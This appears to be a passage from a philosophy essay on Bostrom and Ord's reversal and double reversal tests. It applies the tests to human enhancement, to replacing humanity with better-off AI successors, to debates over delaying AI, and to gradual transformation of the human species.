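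The last answer Bostrom and Ord consider comes from the person-affecting view, on which creating cleverer people instead of others benefits nobody, because the cleverer people would not otherwise exist. They point out that hardly anyone would think it fine to select embryos with a genetic disorder that causes severe intellectual disability. A defender of the person-affecting view needs some other reason to oppose this, perhaps that the existing population would suffer. A similar reason is likely to favour higher intelligence, since a cleverer younger generation could look after the old better and cure more diseases.

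The answer fails more plainly for people who already exist. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent. If a small loss of intelligence would be bad for us, a small gain would be good for us, unless we are already at the best level. A very large increase is harder to assess, because it might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was before. Bostrom and Ord compare this with growing up, which nobody considers bad for children even though it changes them profoundly. The comparison is not exact, since adults already have settled projects and relationships that a sudden transformation might destroy.

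### Cases that pass

Some defenders of the status quo can meet the challenge easily. Bostrom and Ord think we might reasonably decline a safe treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people of the present height, and making everyone taller has no obvious benefit. These things would fit shorter people badly too, which counts against making everyone shorter. A person can therefore justify opposing both changes without believing that evolution or providence produced the ideal human height.

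Bostrom and Ord mention equality as another example in a footnote. If someone's welfare is average for her society, making her either better or worse off increases inequality. Her present position is therefore a local optimum for equality, and this is no coincidence, because what counts as equal depends on how other people are doing.

The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the reversal test in a different way. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it is good for us to be "open to the unbidden", which for parents means accepting children as they come. Here the test applies to how much control parents have over what their children will be like. Parents already influence this through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, the mother's diet and how they raise their children. Anyone who thinks more control would be bad should say whether less would be good. Bostrom and Ord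 read Sandel as thinking that it would. If so, he isn't defending the present level of control.

Passing the test does not show that an objection to enhancement is correct. Kahane and Savulescu reply to Sandel that people's openness to the unbidden also depends on partly arbitrary biological and social factors, and that biomedical treatments might increase it. Cohen's view that existing value deserves preserving offers another way to pass the test. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, develop this view into an argument against enhancement, but conclude that it supports no sweeping objection.

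### Criticisms of the test

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof. He also thinks they overlook one way of meeting that burden and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose. Their wording is indeed too strict if taken literally, because it requires the defender of the status quo to explain why changing the quantity can't improve our position. Someone who opposes a change only because of the cost of switching may agree that the new value would be better, and Bostrom and Ord let her pass the test. It would be more accurate to ask her why neither increasing nor decreasing the quantity is worthwhile.

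In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. In his view, they treat a human being as a collection of separate parameters that engineers could optimise independently.

A dining table and its chairs illustrate how this could matter. Suppose a tall family would gain one unit of comfort from each extra centimetre in the height of the table or the chairs, but would lose three units for every centimetre of mismatch between them. Raising the table alone by a centimetre would leave the family two units worse off, and lowering it alone would leave them four units worse off. The same is true of the chairs. Each height is therefore at a local optimum if the other stays fixed, and this is no coincidence, because a carpenter made them to match. Yet raising both by a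 centimetre would leave the family two units better off. When things have adjusted to one another, it can be common for each to be at a local optimum on its own, even though the whole arrangement could be better.

Kahane and Savulescu partly answer this. They discuss the worry that the brain and body are so interconnected that any improvement will have harmful side effects. They reply that the existing level of serotonin already has a complex mix of good and bad effects, so complexity is no reason to prefer it to another level. This answers an appeal to complexity alone, but not someone who can name the things that fit together, as the critic of extra height can when she points to doorways and car seats. The fit seems fairly loose for intelligence, since people of very different abilities already live in the same families and under the same institutions.

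Nordmann also objects to how Bostrom and Ord assign the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect people to justify not preparing for a future that nobody can know. He compares this to the creationist argument that schools should teach creationism as one more unproven theory because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because creationists ask for equal treatment and don't try to place a burden of proof on biologists. Creationists also evade an overwhelming body of evidence, and opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence on their side.

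The objection about the burden of proof doesn't depend on creationism. *Limits to human enhancement* says that anyone who claims that a change would be an improvement should give convincing arguments for it. Bostrom and Ord can agree, because the reversal test challenges people who claim that a change would be bad, not people who merely doubt that it would be good. Similarly, a juror who finds the prosecution's case weak doesn't have to prove that the defendant is innocent, but a witness who swears to his innocence should be able to say how she knows.

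People can easily confuse the belief that a change would make things worse with doubt that it would make them better, as a report on biotechnology by the US President's Council on Bioethics shows. The council suggested that very long lives might lose some of their worth, and wondered whether people had "already gone too far in increasing longevity". It then said that it didn't want shorter lives and didn't consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord object that the council raised this challenge but didn't pursue it. If the council believes that both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should explain why. If it only doubts that longer lives would be better, it has no claim about the present lifespan to defend.

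Bostrom and Ord accept another limit of the test, that it concerns only consequences. If a person believes that parents have no right to redesign a child, however well the child's life would go, her objecting to changes in both directions isn't a sign of status quo bias. Similarly, someone who finds a stranger rearranging her living room can object to any change without thinking that the furniture was in the best possible place. Bostrom and Ord say that the test can still help where such an objection partly depends on consequences. Nordmann goes further and accuses them of failing to understand approaches to ethics that are based neither on consequences nor on strict duties.

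Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, argues that an increase and a decrease can be bad for different reasons. Raising intelligence might threaten equality, for instance, while lowering it might threaten justice. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the current level is the right one. Too much salt spoils a soup and too little makes it bland, but this shows only that the right amount lies somewhere in between, not that the soup already has it. Birch makes a stronger point when he suggests that we may value intelligence only because our present society rewards it. If so, the belief that more intelligence would be better could itself reflect status quo bias.

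He also objects that the test works only for quantities on a continuous scale. Bostrom and Ord do restrict it to these, and they can address the worry that intelligence isn't a single quantity by considering memory or verbal fluency separately. But many proposals have no opposite. If someone suggested that Denmark switch from Danish to Portuguese, it would be hard to say what the opposite change would be. A Dane who refused would not be claiming that Danish is the best point on some scale.

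## The reversal test applied to replacing humanity

The reversal test requires a change in a single quantity, and replacing humanity is not obviously such a change. A critic must name the quantity before asking someone who refuses the replacement offer why its present value is best. The obvious candidates are the quality of lives, the share of minds that are machines, and resemblance to present human beings.

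### Which quantity changes?

Applying the reversal test to the quality of lives does not help the critic. The offer stipulates that the successors live better than we do by the judge's own standards, so she already agrees that replacement would raise the quality of lives and that higher quality is better. She would probably welcome a medicine that made human lives as good as the successors'. If the critic asks whether it would be good to make lives worse, she can say no without implying that their present quality is ideal.

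The same question is useful against someone who disputes the stipulation. Shiller uses a version of it against people who think that pain and failure give human life its depth, and finds it extremely unlikely that we "lucked into just the right amounts of misery and impediments", or that the best lifespan for an intelligent creature happens to be the human one. Parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that solvency will mean more to them later. Anyone who thinks human frailty is at its ideal level has to explain that coincidence, but someone who grants that the successors would have the ideal level and still rejects replacement does not.

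The reversal test is hard to apply to the share of minds that are machines. Replacement would raise that share from about zero to 100%, but a share of zero can't fall, so there is hardly an opposite change to ask about. It also isn't suspicious for the best value to lie at the bottom of a scale. If machine minds make the world worse in any number, the best number is none. People who want no lead in their drinking water needn't explain why the ideal amount is the lowest possible one, although they do need evidence that lead is harmful. Similarly, someone who wants no machine minds needs a reason for thinking they make things worse, but a critic could demand that reason without a reversal test. A person who rejects replacement may also welcome machine minds alongside human ones and object only to a world with no human beings left.

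Nothing can resemble present human beings more than they resemble themselves, so any change reduces the resemblance. For anyone who values this resemblance, the present is therefore best. This is not a coincidence, just as it is not in Bostrom and Ord's example of equality, where any change in an average person's welfare makes her society less equal. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared by humans and AIs, appeals to a related value. It argues that before replacing ourselves with a vast number of generic AIs, we would have to ask how their lives relate to the pattern that already exists.

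This is an easy way to pass the test. The same defence would work for anything, even a badly designed kettle, because everything resembles itself perfectly. The critic should therefore ask why resemblance to *present* human beings matters. People in 1700 could have said the same about themselves, and someone who is glad that we tolerate slavery less than they did doesn't value resemblance to whoever is alive at the time. She may value particular traits, such as the capacity for love or laughter. But present humans don't by definition have as much of those traits as possible, so the critic can apply the test again to each trait, and the offer lets the successors have as much of it as she thinks best.

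The size of the change is a further difficulty, since Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. The human population can rise as well as fall, and few people believe that eight billion is exactly right. One person might prefer five billion and another twenty billion, but both can object to zero without defending the present figure, because zero is so far below either ideal.

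The reversal test is therefore a fair challenge to people who say that some human trait, such as lifespan or proneness to grief, is now at its best level. It does not challenge someone who accepts that the successors' traits would be better but still wants human beings to continue.

### Swapping the roles

A different kind of reversal keeps both civilisations and exchanges their places. Suppose that conscious machines have lived on Earth for 300,000 years and could peacefully make way for human beings. As in the original offer, the machines live better than the human beings would, by the judge's own standards. Would it be better if human beings took over? Her answers to the two cases can form four patterns:

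| Humans exist and machines could follow | Machines exist and humans could follow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans | Keeps machines | She gives weight to whatever already exists |
| Keeps humans | Chooses humans | She favours human beings in either position |
| Chooses machines | Keeps machines | She goes by how well each civilisation lives |
| Chooses machines | Chooses humans | She likes change |

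However, her motives may be mixed. Let *q* be the advantage of the machines' lives, *w* the extra weight she gives to human beings, and *s* the extra weight she gives to whichever civilisation already exists, all in the same units. In the first world, she keeps humanity if *w* + *s* is greater than *q*. In the second world, the machine civilisation already exists, so *s* counts in its favour and she chooses human beings only if *w* is greater than *q* + *s*.

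Suppose *q* is 10, *w* is 6 and *s* is 5. In the first world she keeps humanity, because *w* + *s* is 11 and *q* is 10. In the second she keeps the machines, because *q* + *s* is 15 and *w* is 6. She switches because she gives weight to what exists. If *w* were 16, she would favor humanity in both worlds, by 21 to 10 and then by 16 to 15, and we couldn't tell from her answers that she still gave existing things the same weight.

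An experimenter could separate the two weights by gradually improving the machines' lives and noting when the respondent changes sides. The respondent does so when *q* reaches *w* + *s* in the first world and *w* − *s* in the second. If those values are 11 and 1, then *w* is half their sum, or 6, and *s* is half their difference, or 5. A critic could then attribute 5 of the 11 units that had supported humanity to a preference for what exists.

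Cohen's view would make that preference reasonable. The judge might also change sides for other reasons. If she imagines she is one of the machines, she may be as loyal to them as she was to human beings, so she should consider both worlds as an outsider. Another possible reason is that the human beings in the second world would have no history, and so no Homer and no grandparents. Someone who values humanity for its history could therefore leave the machines in place without caring about existing things in general.

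### The view from *Australopithecus*

Something like a replacement has already happened in our own ancestry. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. If the tribe had refused, there would have been no poetry and no anaesthetics. Most people are glad that creatures like these gave way to human beings. A critic might ask why our own successors shouldn't one day be equally glad that we gave way to them.

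They probably would be, but our gladness is a preference for what now exists. If the tribe had chosen gentle, sleepy descendants who most enjoyed lying in the sun, those descendants would also be glad, and they would be horrified by the idea of a species that invented artillery. A critic who dismisses our attachment to humanity as existence bias has to discount this gladness for the same reason.

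If the critic points instead to benefits the tribe couldn't have foreseen, the tribe's choice becomes quite different from the replacement offer. The tribe would have had to trust in pleasures it couldn't imagine, whereas the successors' lives are stipulated to be better by standards the judge already holds. The tribe presumably valued things such as food, safety and company, and modern human life does very well on food but perhaps less well on company. The example is a good reason not to dismiss an actual proposal just because nobody can picture its benefits, but it helps little in deciding whether to refuse successors whose advantages we understand and accept.

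### Shiller's principle

People can argue that the preference for humanity is unjustified without using a reversal, as Shiller does in his argument for artificial replacement. The offer already includes his assumptions that people can build minds like ours without our failings, and that those minds would live better. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created an artificial mind, but points out that this doubt doesn't affect the moral question. The contentious premise is his Future Beneficence Principle, according to which we should make a fairly small sacrifice for the sake of much better lives later, whoever lives them.

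Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with the widely accepted rule against enriching ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations. Anyone who accepts the rule but rejects the principle must explain why harming future generations is so different from failing to benefit them. One explanation is that we must not lower people's well-being but needn't raise it. Shiller replies that when our choice determines who is born, we can neither raise nor lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose between populations, and a duty not to choose the worse-off population looks very much like a duty to choose the better-off one.

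Another explanation takes history's current course as a baseline. On this view, we may leave that course alone but may not divert it for the worse. Shiller doubts that any such course exists when the future depends so heavily on what we do. A critic could add that status quo bias would make this explanation seem more natural than it is, because the explanation treats whatever would have happened anyway as the standard.

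Shiller's comparison with climate policy is incomplete. Climate policy affects which human beings will live, but the people who exist will be human whatever we decide, so our judgments about it can't show whether it also matters that human beings exist at all. Similarly, a woman can prefer having a healthy child to having a sickly one, whichever child that turns out to be, without agreeing that a healthy stranger would be just as good.

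The same gap affects Shiller's appeal to the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller extends this principle to artificial offspring and considers it morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon. That may well be irrelevant, but Savulescu's principle compares possible children of the same parents, so it covers artificial creatures only if they count as our children. A person who refuses the offer is likely to deny that they do.

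Shiller's principle also applies only if the sacrifice is fairly small. He has in mind the comfort of the last generations, but if the end of humanity is itself a grave loss to us, the sacrifice is too large for the principle to apply. He answers that it isn't easy to see what is valuable in us that successors couldn't also have. One possibility he mentions is naturalness, meaning being a product of undirected natural forces, which artificial creatures lack by definition. He thinks it ad hoc to treat this as a chief virtue.

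Like resemblance, naturalness would easily pass the reversal test, so a critic has to object instead that the appeal to it is ad hoc. That objection is fair only if the person began to value natural origins when she needed an argument against replacement. Many people already value them, as when they prefer a wild forest to a plantation.

### Barnett and the case for delaying AI

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, accuses people who want to slow AI down of bias. He mainly means effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of them reason that extinction would destroy an immense future, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a long delay to AI.

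Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts this reasoning for a giant asteroid, which could leave a dead planet and prevent the 10²³ or more human lives that Bostrom thinks space might eventually support. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably remain and could spread through space themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He writes that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical one.

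He therefore thinks the usual case for delay depends on prioritising the continuation of our species, regardless of the value AIs might create. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he says this priority probably comes from an automatic bias towards human beings. His own view starts from the premise that future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. His second premise is that we shouldn't discriminate against them over arbitrary differences, such as silicon instead of carbon, or deep learning instead of natural selection.

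Hardly anyone defends arbitrary discrimination, but people can doubt the first premise, and so favour delay, without any special fondness for their species. *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the possibility that only a tiny subset of useful information processing is conscious, in which case a civilisation of highly capable machines might contain no experience. Barnett finds such doubts unconvincing for systems as sophisticated as those he expects. He adds that even if the doubts were correct, supporters of delay would have to show that delay would permanently change the far future and not just postpone the same outcome. Both replies are serious reasons to think that supporters of delay are mistaken, but they don't show that those supporters are biased.

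Others want time to give AI systems cooperative instincts and reliable ways of making agreements, so that the future goes well whoever controls it. Barnett replies that people might use the extra time badly, for example by entrenching human dominance, so this too is a disagreement about what a delay would achieve.

Survey results that a respondent quoted to Barnett fit his diagnosis poorly. Effective altruists said whether they agreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. Overall, 22% agreed and about 47% disagreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. If loyalty to the species were the main reason for worrying about AI, one would expect the most worried people to agree *less* often than the rest. (They may, of course, have been thinking of digital minds that human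 beings had chosen and shaped.)

Some critics think Barnett's standard for moral importance is too low. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects to the belief that future AIs are morally worthy simply because they have goals, and says it leads people like Barnett to regard the demise of humans as no big deal. The first part of this objection has some basis. Barnett is influenced by preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences, and he thinks this theory could give weight to an AI's preferences even if its inner states don't precisely match biological ones. But the second part conflicts with Barnett's statements that it would be "a devastating tragedy" if every human being died and that he doesn't want anyone to be forcibly replaced.

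### Transition costs and people now alive

Someone might also refuse the offer because of transition costs, the hardships people could face as humanity died out. As births fell, schools would close, carers would become scarce, and people would grow old in emptying towns. Shiller's argument requires that humanity could end in relative comfort. He thinks it could, because the last humans would have the company of their artificial progeny as well as one another.

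Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives can be more meaningful if human-like lives continue after we die, which he calls a collective afterlife, and that artificial offspring could provide this. That might spare the last generation some of the despair an empty future would cause, but only if they could see the successors as heirs.

Bostrom and Ord's reply about intelligence also applies here, since the burdens would end and the benefits might last for millions of years. But parents who pay for new schools do it for their own children, whereas the last human generations would bear the burdens for the successors. Even so, the replacement offer stipulates that people live out long and comfortable lives, which should remove any objection based purely on those burdens, so someone who still refuses has a different main reason.

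Many people now alive also want humanity to continue, and that wish may itself give them a moral claim to its continuation. In the online discussion *There are two moral worldviews*, Nina Panickssery says that she opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, and she expects most people to share her wish for descendants. Another participant thinks any moral theory that ignores current humans' preference not to be replaced must be defective. Barnett's sympathy for preference utilitarianism gives him a reason to agree. Under that theory, frustrating the preference would be a loss even if a bias produced it, unless only preferences that would survive reflection count.

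How much the preference matters depends on whether the successors' interests also count. On a person-affecting view, their happiness is no reason to create them, so even a mild preference among existing people could settle the question. If possible beings are given equal weight, however, the well-being of a much larger civilisation could soon outweigh the wishes of eight billion people.

People now alive also have interests that favour building powerful AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If *x* is the probability that AI immediately kills everyone, building it raises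 average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Barnett weighs the lives in a similar way. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. With eight billion people alive, a one-point reduction would prevent 80 million expected deaths. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during the ten years, and Barnett estimates that a delay of that length would lead to the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved.

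Both calculations count the benefits of AI to people who already exist, and Bostrom expressly sets aside digital minds with moral status, so neither is an argument for replacing humanity. Someone could accept every figure and still refuse the replacement offer, because the future that makes the gamble worthwhile is one in which humans survive and live for centuries.

The two outcomes could coincide if existing people became the successors. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler describes a "benign" form of extinction in which humanity disappears but its members live on as part of a posthuman species. These people would still be alive, so they could complain only that humanity had ended.

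## The double reversal test and gradual transformation

In gradual transformation, humanity changes into something very different through many small steps, each building on the last. If existing people became the successors, they might change so slowly that nobody ever had to decide whether to replace humanity. The reversal test offers little guidance on very large changes, but a critic could apply it to each of these steps. Bostrom and Ord also propose a more demanding version, the double reversal test, which considers whether people who have offset a natural change should undo the offset once that change vanishes.

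### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord introduce the test with a thought experiment. A hazardous chemical has entered the water supply and will give everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage, so people should surely take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish from the water. People's brains will gradually recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will become more intelligent than anyone was before the disaster. Should they prevent this, perhaps by pouring more poison into the water or having simple brain surgery?

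Bostrom and Ord think that would be absurd. But if people leave the water alone, they end up where they would have been if a healthy population had taken the therapy. If that result is good after a poisoning, it should also be good without one. The general procedure is as follows:

1. Someone thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall.
2. We ask her to imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the quantity in one direction, and whether it would be good to offset this.
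3. If she says yes, we ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention when the natural factor is about to vanish.
4. If she says no, there is a strong though not conclusive case for making the intervention even if the natural factor never appears.

The test sets two meanings of "status quo" against each other. The status quo can be the present value of the quantity, or it can be whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) calls these the "average value" and "default position" conceptions. Suppose average intelligence is 100, the poison lowers it by 10 points, and the therapy raises it by 10. A person's aim then determines what she does:

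| Aim | When the poison arrives | When the poison vanishes | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the average at 100 | Takes the therapy | Reverses the therapy | 100 |
| Leave things alone | Refuses the therapy | Does nothing | 100 |
| Have higher intelligence | Takes the therapy | Does nothing | 110 |

Most people would probably act as in the bottom row. If they opposed enhancement to keep the average at 100, they should reverse the therapy. If they opposed it to leave things alone, they should have refused the therapy. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that people who switch between these meanings of the status quo have an unprincipled attachment to the present level. Someone who thinks more intelligence is better has a single reason for both answers, but that reason also supports enhancing a healthy population.

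The usual replies to the simple reversal test work less well against the double reversal test. If evolution had made 100 the best level, people would have reason to return to it. If cleverer people would invent deadlier weapons, they would do so however they became cleverer. The people who benefit already exist, so a person-affecting view counts their gain. Bostrom and Ord therefore hold that anyone who decides, all things considered, against reversing the therapy has already taken these arguments into account. They accept that the two situations may differ in ways that don't concern consequences, such as whether people bring about an outcome or merely allow it. They also consider whether people would find the change less upsetting after living with the therapy for years, but doubt that this would matter much.

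Some objections to change survive the test. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, people might sensibly take growth hormone and then stop once the threat passed, because their current height suits their doorways and cars. Objections to longer healthy lives are harder to defend. If pollution were about to shorten healthy life, most people would welcome a treatment that slowed ageing enough to compensate. Once the air cleared, the treatment would extend healthy life beyond its old length, and someone who still wanted to keep the old lifespan would have to recommend something like heavy smoking to offset the gain.

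Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to worries about inequality. In their example, only the rich can afford the therapy, and the poison threatens their intelligence. If the rich took the therapy and the poison later wore off, hardly anyone would want them to inject themselves with a neurotoxin. Bostrom and Ord take this as a strong reason to develop the therapy even if it makes society less equal, although they think making it affordable through public health care would be better still.

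### What the treatment costs

In a 2009 chapter on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Christian Weidemann grants that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but thinks it can confuse matters. In many decisions about human enhancement, the practical question may be precisely whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

The poisoned-water case includes the cost of adapting to higher intelligence, because schools have to adapt to cleverer children whether a therapy made them cleverer or the poison wore off. It omits the cost of getting the therapy, because people have already paid for it by the time the poison vanishes, and undoing it would be a further expense.

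Suppose that higher intelligence adds 10 units of value, adapting to it subtracts 6, giving the therapy subtracts 7, and reversing the therapy subtracts 3. The poison would subtract 20. When the poison arrives, the therapy is worthwhile because it prevents a loss of 20 units and subtracts only 7. When the poison disappears, letting intelligence rise adds 10 − 6 = 4 units, while reversing the therapy would forfeit those 4 and subtract 3 more. Without the poison, however, the therapy would have yielded 10 − 6 − 7 = −3. Someone who takes the therapy, refuses to reverse it, and opposes giving it to a healthy population is therefore right in all three cases.

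Bostrom and Ord can answer that they stipulate an affordable therapy, which makes the 7 much smaller. This is a fair defence of the thought experiment, but as Weidemann's criticism implies, someone would still have to find out the cost of an actual treatment. Bostrom and Ord could also improve the last question by asking whether people should accept a free and painless reversal, since reversing the therapy seems absurd partly because it would involve poison or brain surgery. If the therapy had a dial, turning it back to 100 would seem much less strange, although most people might still see no reason to do it.

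### Repeating the test

Another objection is that enhancing healthy people, unlike treating poisoning in an emergency, would set a precedent that might lead to further enhancement. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord reply that the objector must show both that direct enhancement is significantly more likely to lead to further enhancement and that further enhancement would be bad. To challenge the second claim, they imagine a series of disasters. Each releases a neurotoxin, people take a therapy to compensate, and their intelligence rises when the toxin disappears. By the end, average intelligence is much higher than it is today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should at any point have left the damage untreated, or kept the toxin to prevent the rise.

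There may be a level beyond which higher average intelligence makes things worse, even if it is hard to name. If each disaster eventually raises the average by 10 points and the best average is 145, the rise from 140 to 150 makes no difference and every later rise makes things worse. Nobody has lived in a society with an average of 140, so our intuitions are a poor guide to whether its members should stop there. The repeated version is a much stronger argument against the view that higher intelligence is always bad than against the view that it might be bad beyond some unknown level.

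The pattern can be adapted to humanity. Suppose a slow genetic decline begins to weaken human memory. Engineers develop a permanent artificial part that replaces some of the failing brain tissue and restores memory to today's level. When the decline ends several generations later and the surrounding tissue recovers, people have better memories than we do and are slightly less biological. Few of them want to give up the improvement. The same cycle of decline, repair and recovery then happens with sight, and later with attention, strength and the ability to read faces. Eventually very little of the original human body and brain remains. The test is whether we can identify a step at which someone should have objected.

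Refusing the first artificial part would mean letting people lose their memories, which is a lot to lose for the sake of staying biological. It is less obvious that they should keep the part after the decline has ended. In the poisoned-water case, people could return to the old level only by damaging themselves. Here they might have the part removed and let natural tissue grow back, and someone who values having a human body might sensibly want that. That person accepted the part because the alternative was worse, as someone with a broken leg accepts crutches.

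People also become both more capable and less biological. They may choose to keep the artificial part because they think better memory is worth a small loss of something they value. That doesn't commit them to thinking that the loss is zero or that the next one will be equally small.

### Ten steps

A numerical example shows how small losses can add up. Suppose humanity goes through ten steps, one in each generation, and each adds 3 units of welfare. Judged by the first generation's values, step *k* also causes a loss of *k* units, from 1 at the first step to 10 at the tenth. The losses grow because the early steps replace things the first generation hardly misses, such as worn-out joints, while the later ones change things it cares about deeply, such as how people fall in love. Suppose also that each generation, judging by its own values, sees a loss of only 1 unit in the step it takes.

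| Step | Welfare gained | Loss by the first generation's values | Net result | Running total | Running total if every loss counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −3 | 12 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | −4 | −7 | 14 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | −5 | −12 | 16 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | −6 | −18 | 18 |
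| 10 | 3 | 10 | −7 | −25 | 20 |

By the first generation's values, steps 1 and 2 are improvements, step 3 breaks even, and every later step makes things worse. The ten steps together gain 30 units and lose 55, a net loss of 25. Yet each generation correctly calculates, by its own values, a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, so humanity accepts all ten steps.

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar pattern, "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. A stock can then dwindle to almost nothing while each generation notices only a modest decline.

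The first generation may be wrong. If the bias argument is correct, its members are counting mere familiarity as value. If bias accounts for more than about 45% of each loss in the table, the genuine losses total less than 30 and the whole series is an improvement. Even then, it might be better to stop early. If the losses are halved, for example, steps 1 to 5 are gains, step 6 breaks even, and the last four steps make things worse.

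Later generations may be biased too, since existence bias would incline them to approve of whatever they had become. Status quo bias could also help the gradual transformation continue, because it leads each generation to compare the next step with its own condition rather than ours.

### Resisting the end point

One can avoid the end point by accepting the early steps and rejecting a later one. In the example, the first generation would want humanity to stop after step 2 or 3. People often have good reason to draw a line somewhere within a vague range, even if the steps are so small that a critic might call the line arbitrary. A voting age is sensible, for example, even though no particular birthday turns a child into an adult. It is harder to get later generations to respect the line. If a generation lasts 30 years, step 4 comes 90 years after step 1, and the people who face it see a gain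 of 3 and a loss of 1. To stop them, the first generation would have to bind them by a rule they don't want to follow, or persuade them to keep caring about what it valued.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws a line of this kind in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), between moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical enhancement, which improves them far beyond that. He defends some moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement. He accepts that radically enhanced abilities could be extremely useful, but argues that much of what we value in human activities depends on our being able to identify with the people who do them. We can imagine ourselves in the place of a marathon runner fighting exhaustion, but it would be much harder to identify with someone who covered the distance in a few minutes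 without getting tired.

The simple reversal test has little force against this position. Agar need not claim that present human abilities are at a local optimum, because he can welcome a small increase in them and still think a very large one would be bad. Repeated enhancement is a bigger problem for him, since many moderate enhancements could add up to a radical one. If "currently possible" means possible for whoever is alive at the time, every step in the series could be moderate, and Agar's distinction would permit the radical result. To exclude it, he has to measure every step from human beings as they are today.

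Keeping the first reference point makes the growing loss visible, but anyone who does so has to explain why today's human beings should be the standard. Without claiming authority over later generations, she can answer that she is deciding whether to begin the transformation, that she has to decide by her own values, and that their later approval proves no more here than it did in the *Australopithecus* example.

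But some changes in values are improvements, such as the growing intolerance of slavery since 1700. The first reference point deserves more weight when later generations stop caring about something because an artificial part has altered their feelings, and less when they stop caring because they have learned something.

One could also say that every step is an improvement but the end point is still worse than the beginning. This requires denying that "better than" is transitive. If it is transitive, then whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. Most people assume that "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is.

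Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), challenges the assumption that "worse than" is transitive. Most people think that two years of terrible torture would be less bad than slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. They say the same each time the pain becomes a little milder and lasts much longer. In an extremely long life, the series could eventually reach an irritation no worse than mosquito bites. If "worse than" is transitive, this lifelong irritation must be worse than the torture, but almost nobody believes that. Temkin suggests that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Duration is important when two pains are almost equally intense, but it can't make up for the difference between torture and a mosquito bite.

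Someone might say the same about gradual transformation, arguing that the extra welfare outweighs the barely noticeable loss of humanity between neighbouring steps but not the much greater loss between the first generation and the last. The ten-step example doesn't require Temkin's idea, because the totals are consistent on either set of values. His idea becomes relevant when one judge, whose values stay the same, approves of every step and is still appalled by the result.

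This answer leaves her without a best choice. If each stage is better than the one before it, and the first is better than the last, then whichever stage she picks, another is better. She might even pay to go back from the last stage to the first and then pay for all ten steps again. If the changes were irreversible, she couldn't repeat the cycle, but she would still have to decide where to stop. Temkin himself treats giving up transitivity as one of several unattractive options. It is simpler to say that some of the later steps are bad even though nobody can identify the first bad one.

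### Has humanity ended, or only changed?

Anyone who wants the series to stop before humanity ends needs to know what would count as humanity's end. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns begins with a dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. On this definition, humanity would end when the last member of *Homo sapiens* died. She finds this too simple because humanity might end while human beings survive. For example, a catastrophe might leave one man and one woman who could feed themselves but never rebuild the population. A virus might destroy everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. Or everyone might live a wretched life under a totalitarian world government.

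These cases might suggest that humanity consists of reason, culture and flourishing, whoever has them. Bostrom similarly defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and thinks that changing into another species might be very desirable. Ord would count new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account it would end if people uploaded their minds into machines, even if the machines could do everything we can. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without human beings would be no better than human extinction.

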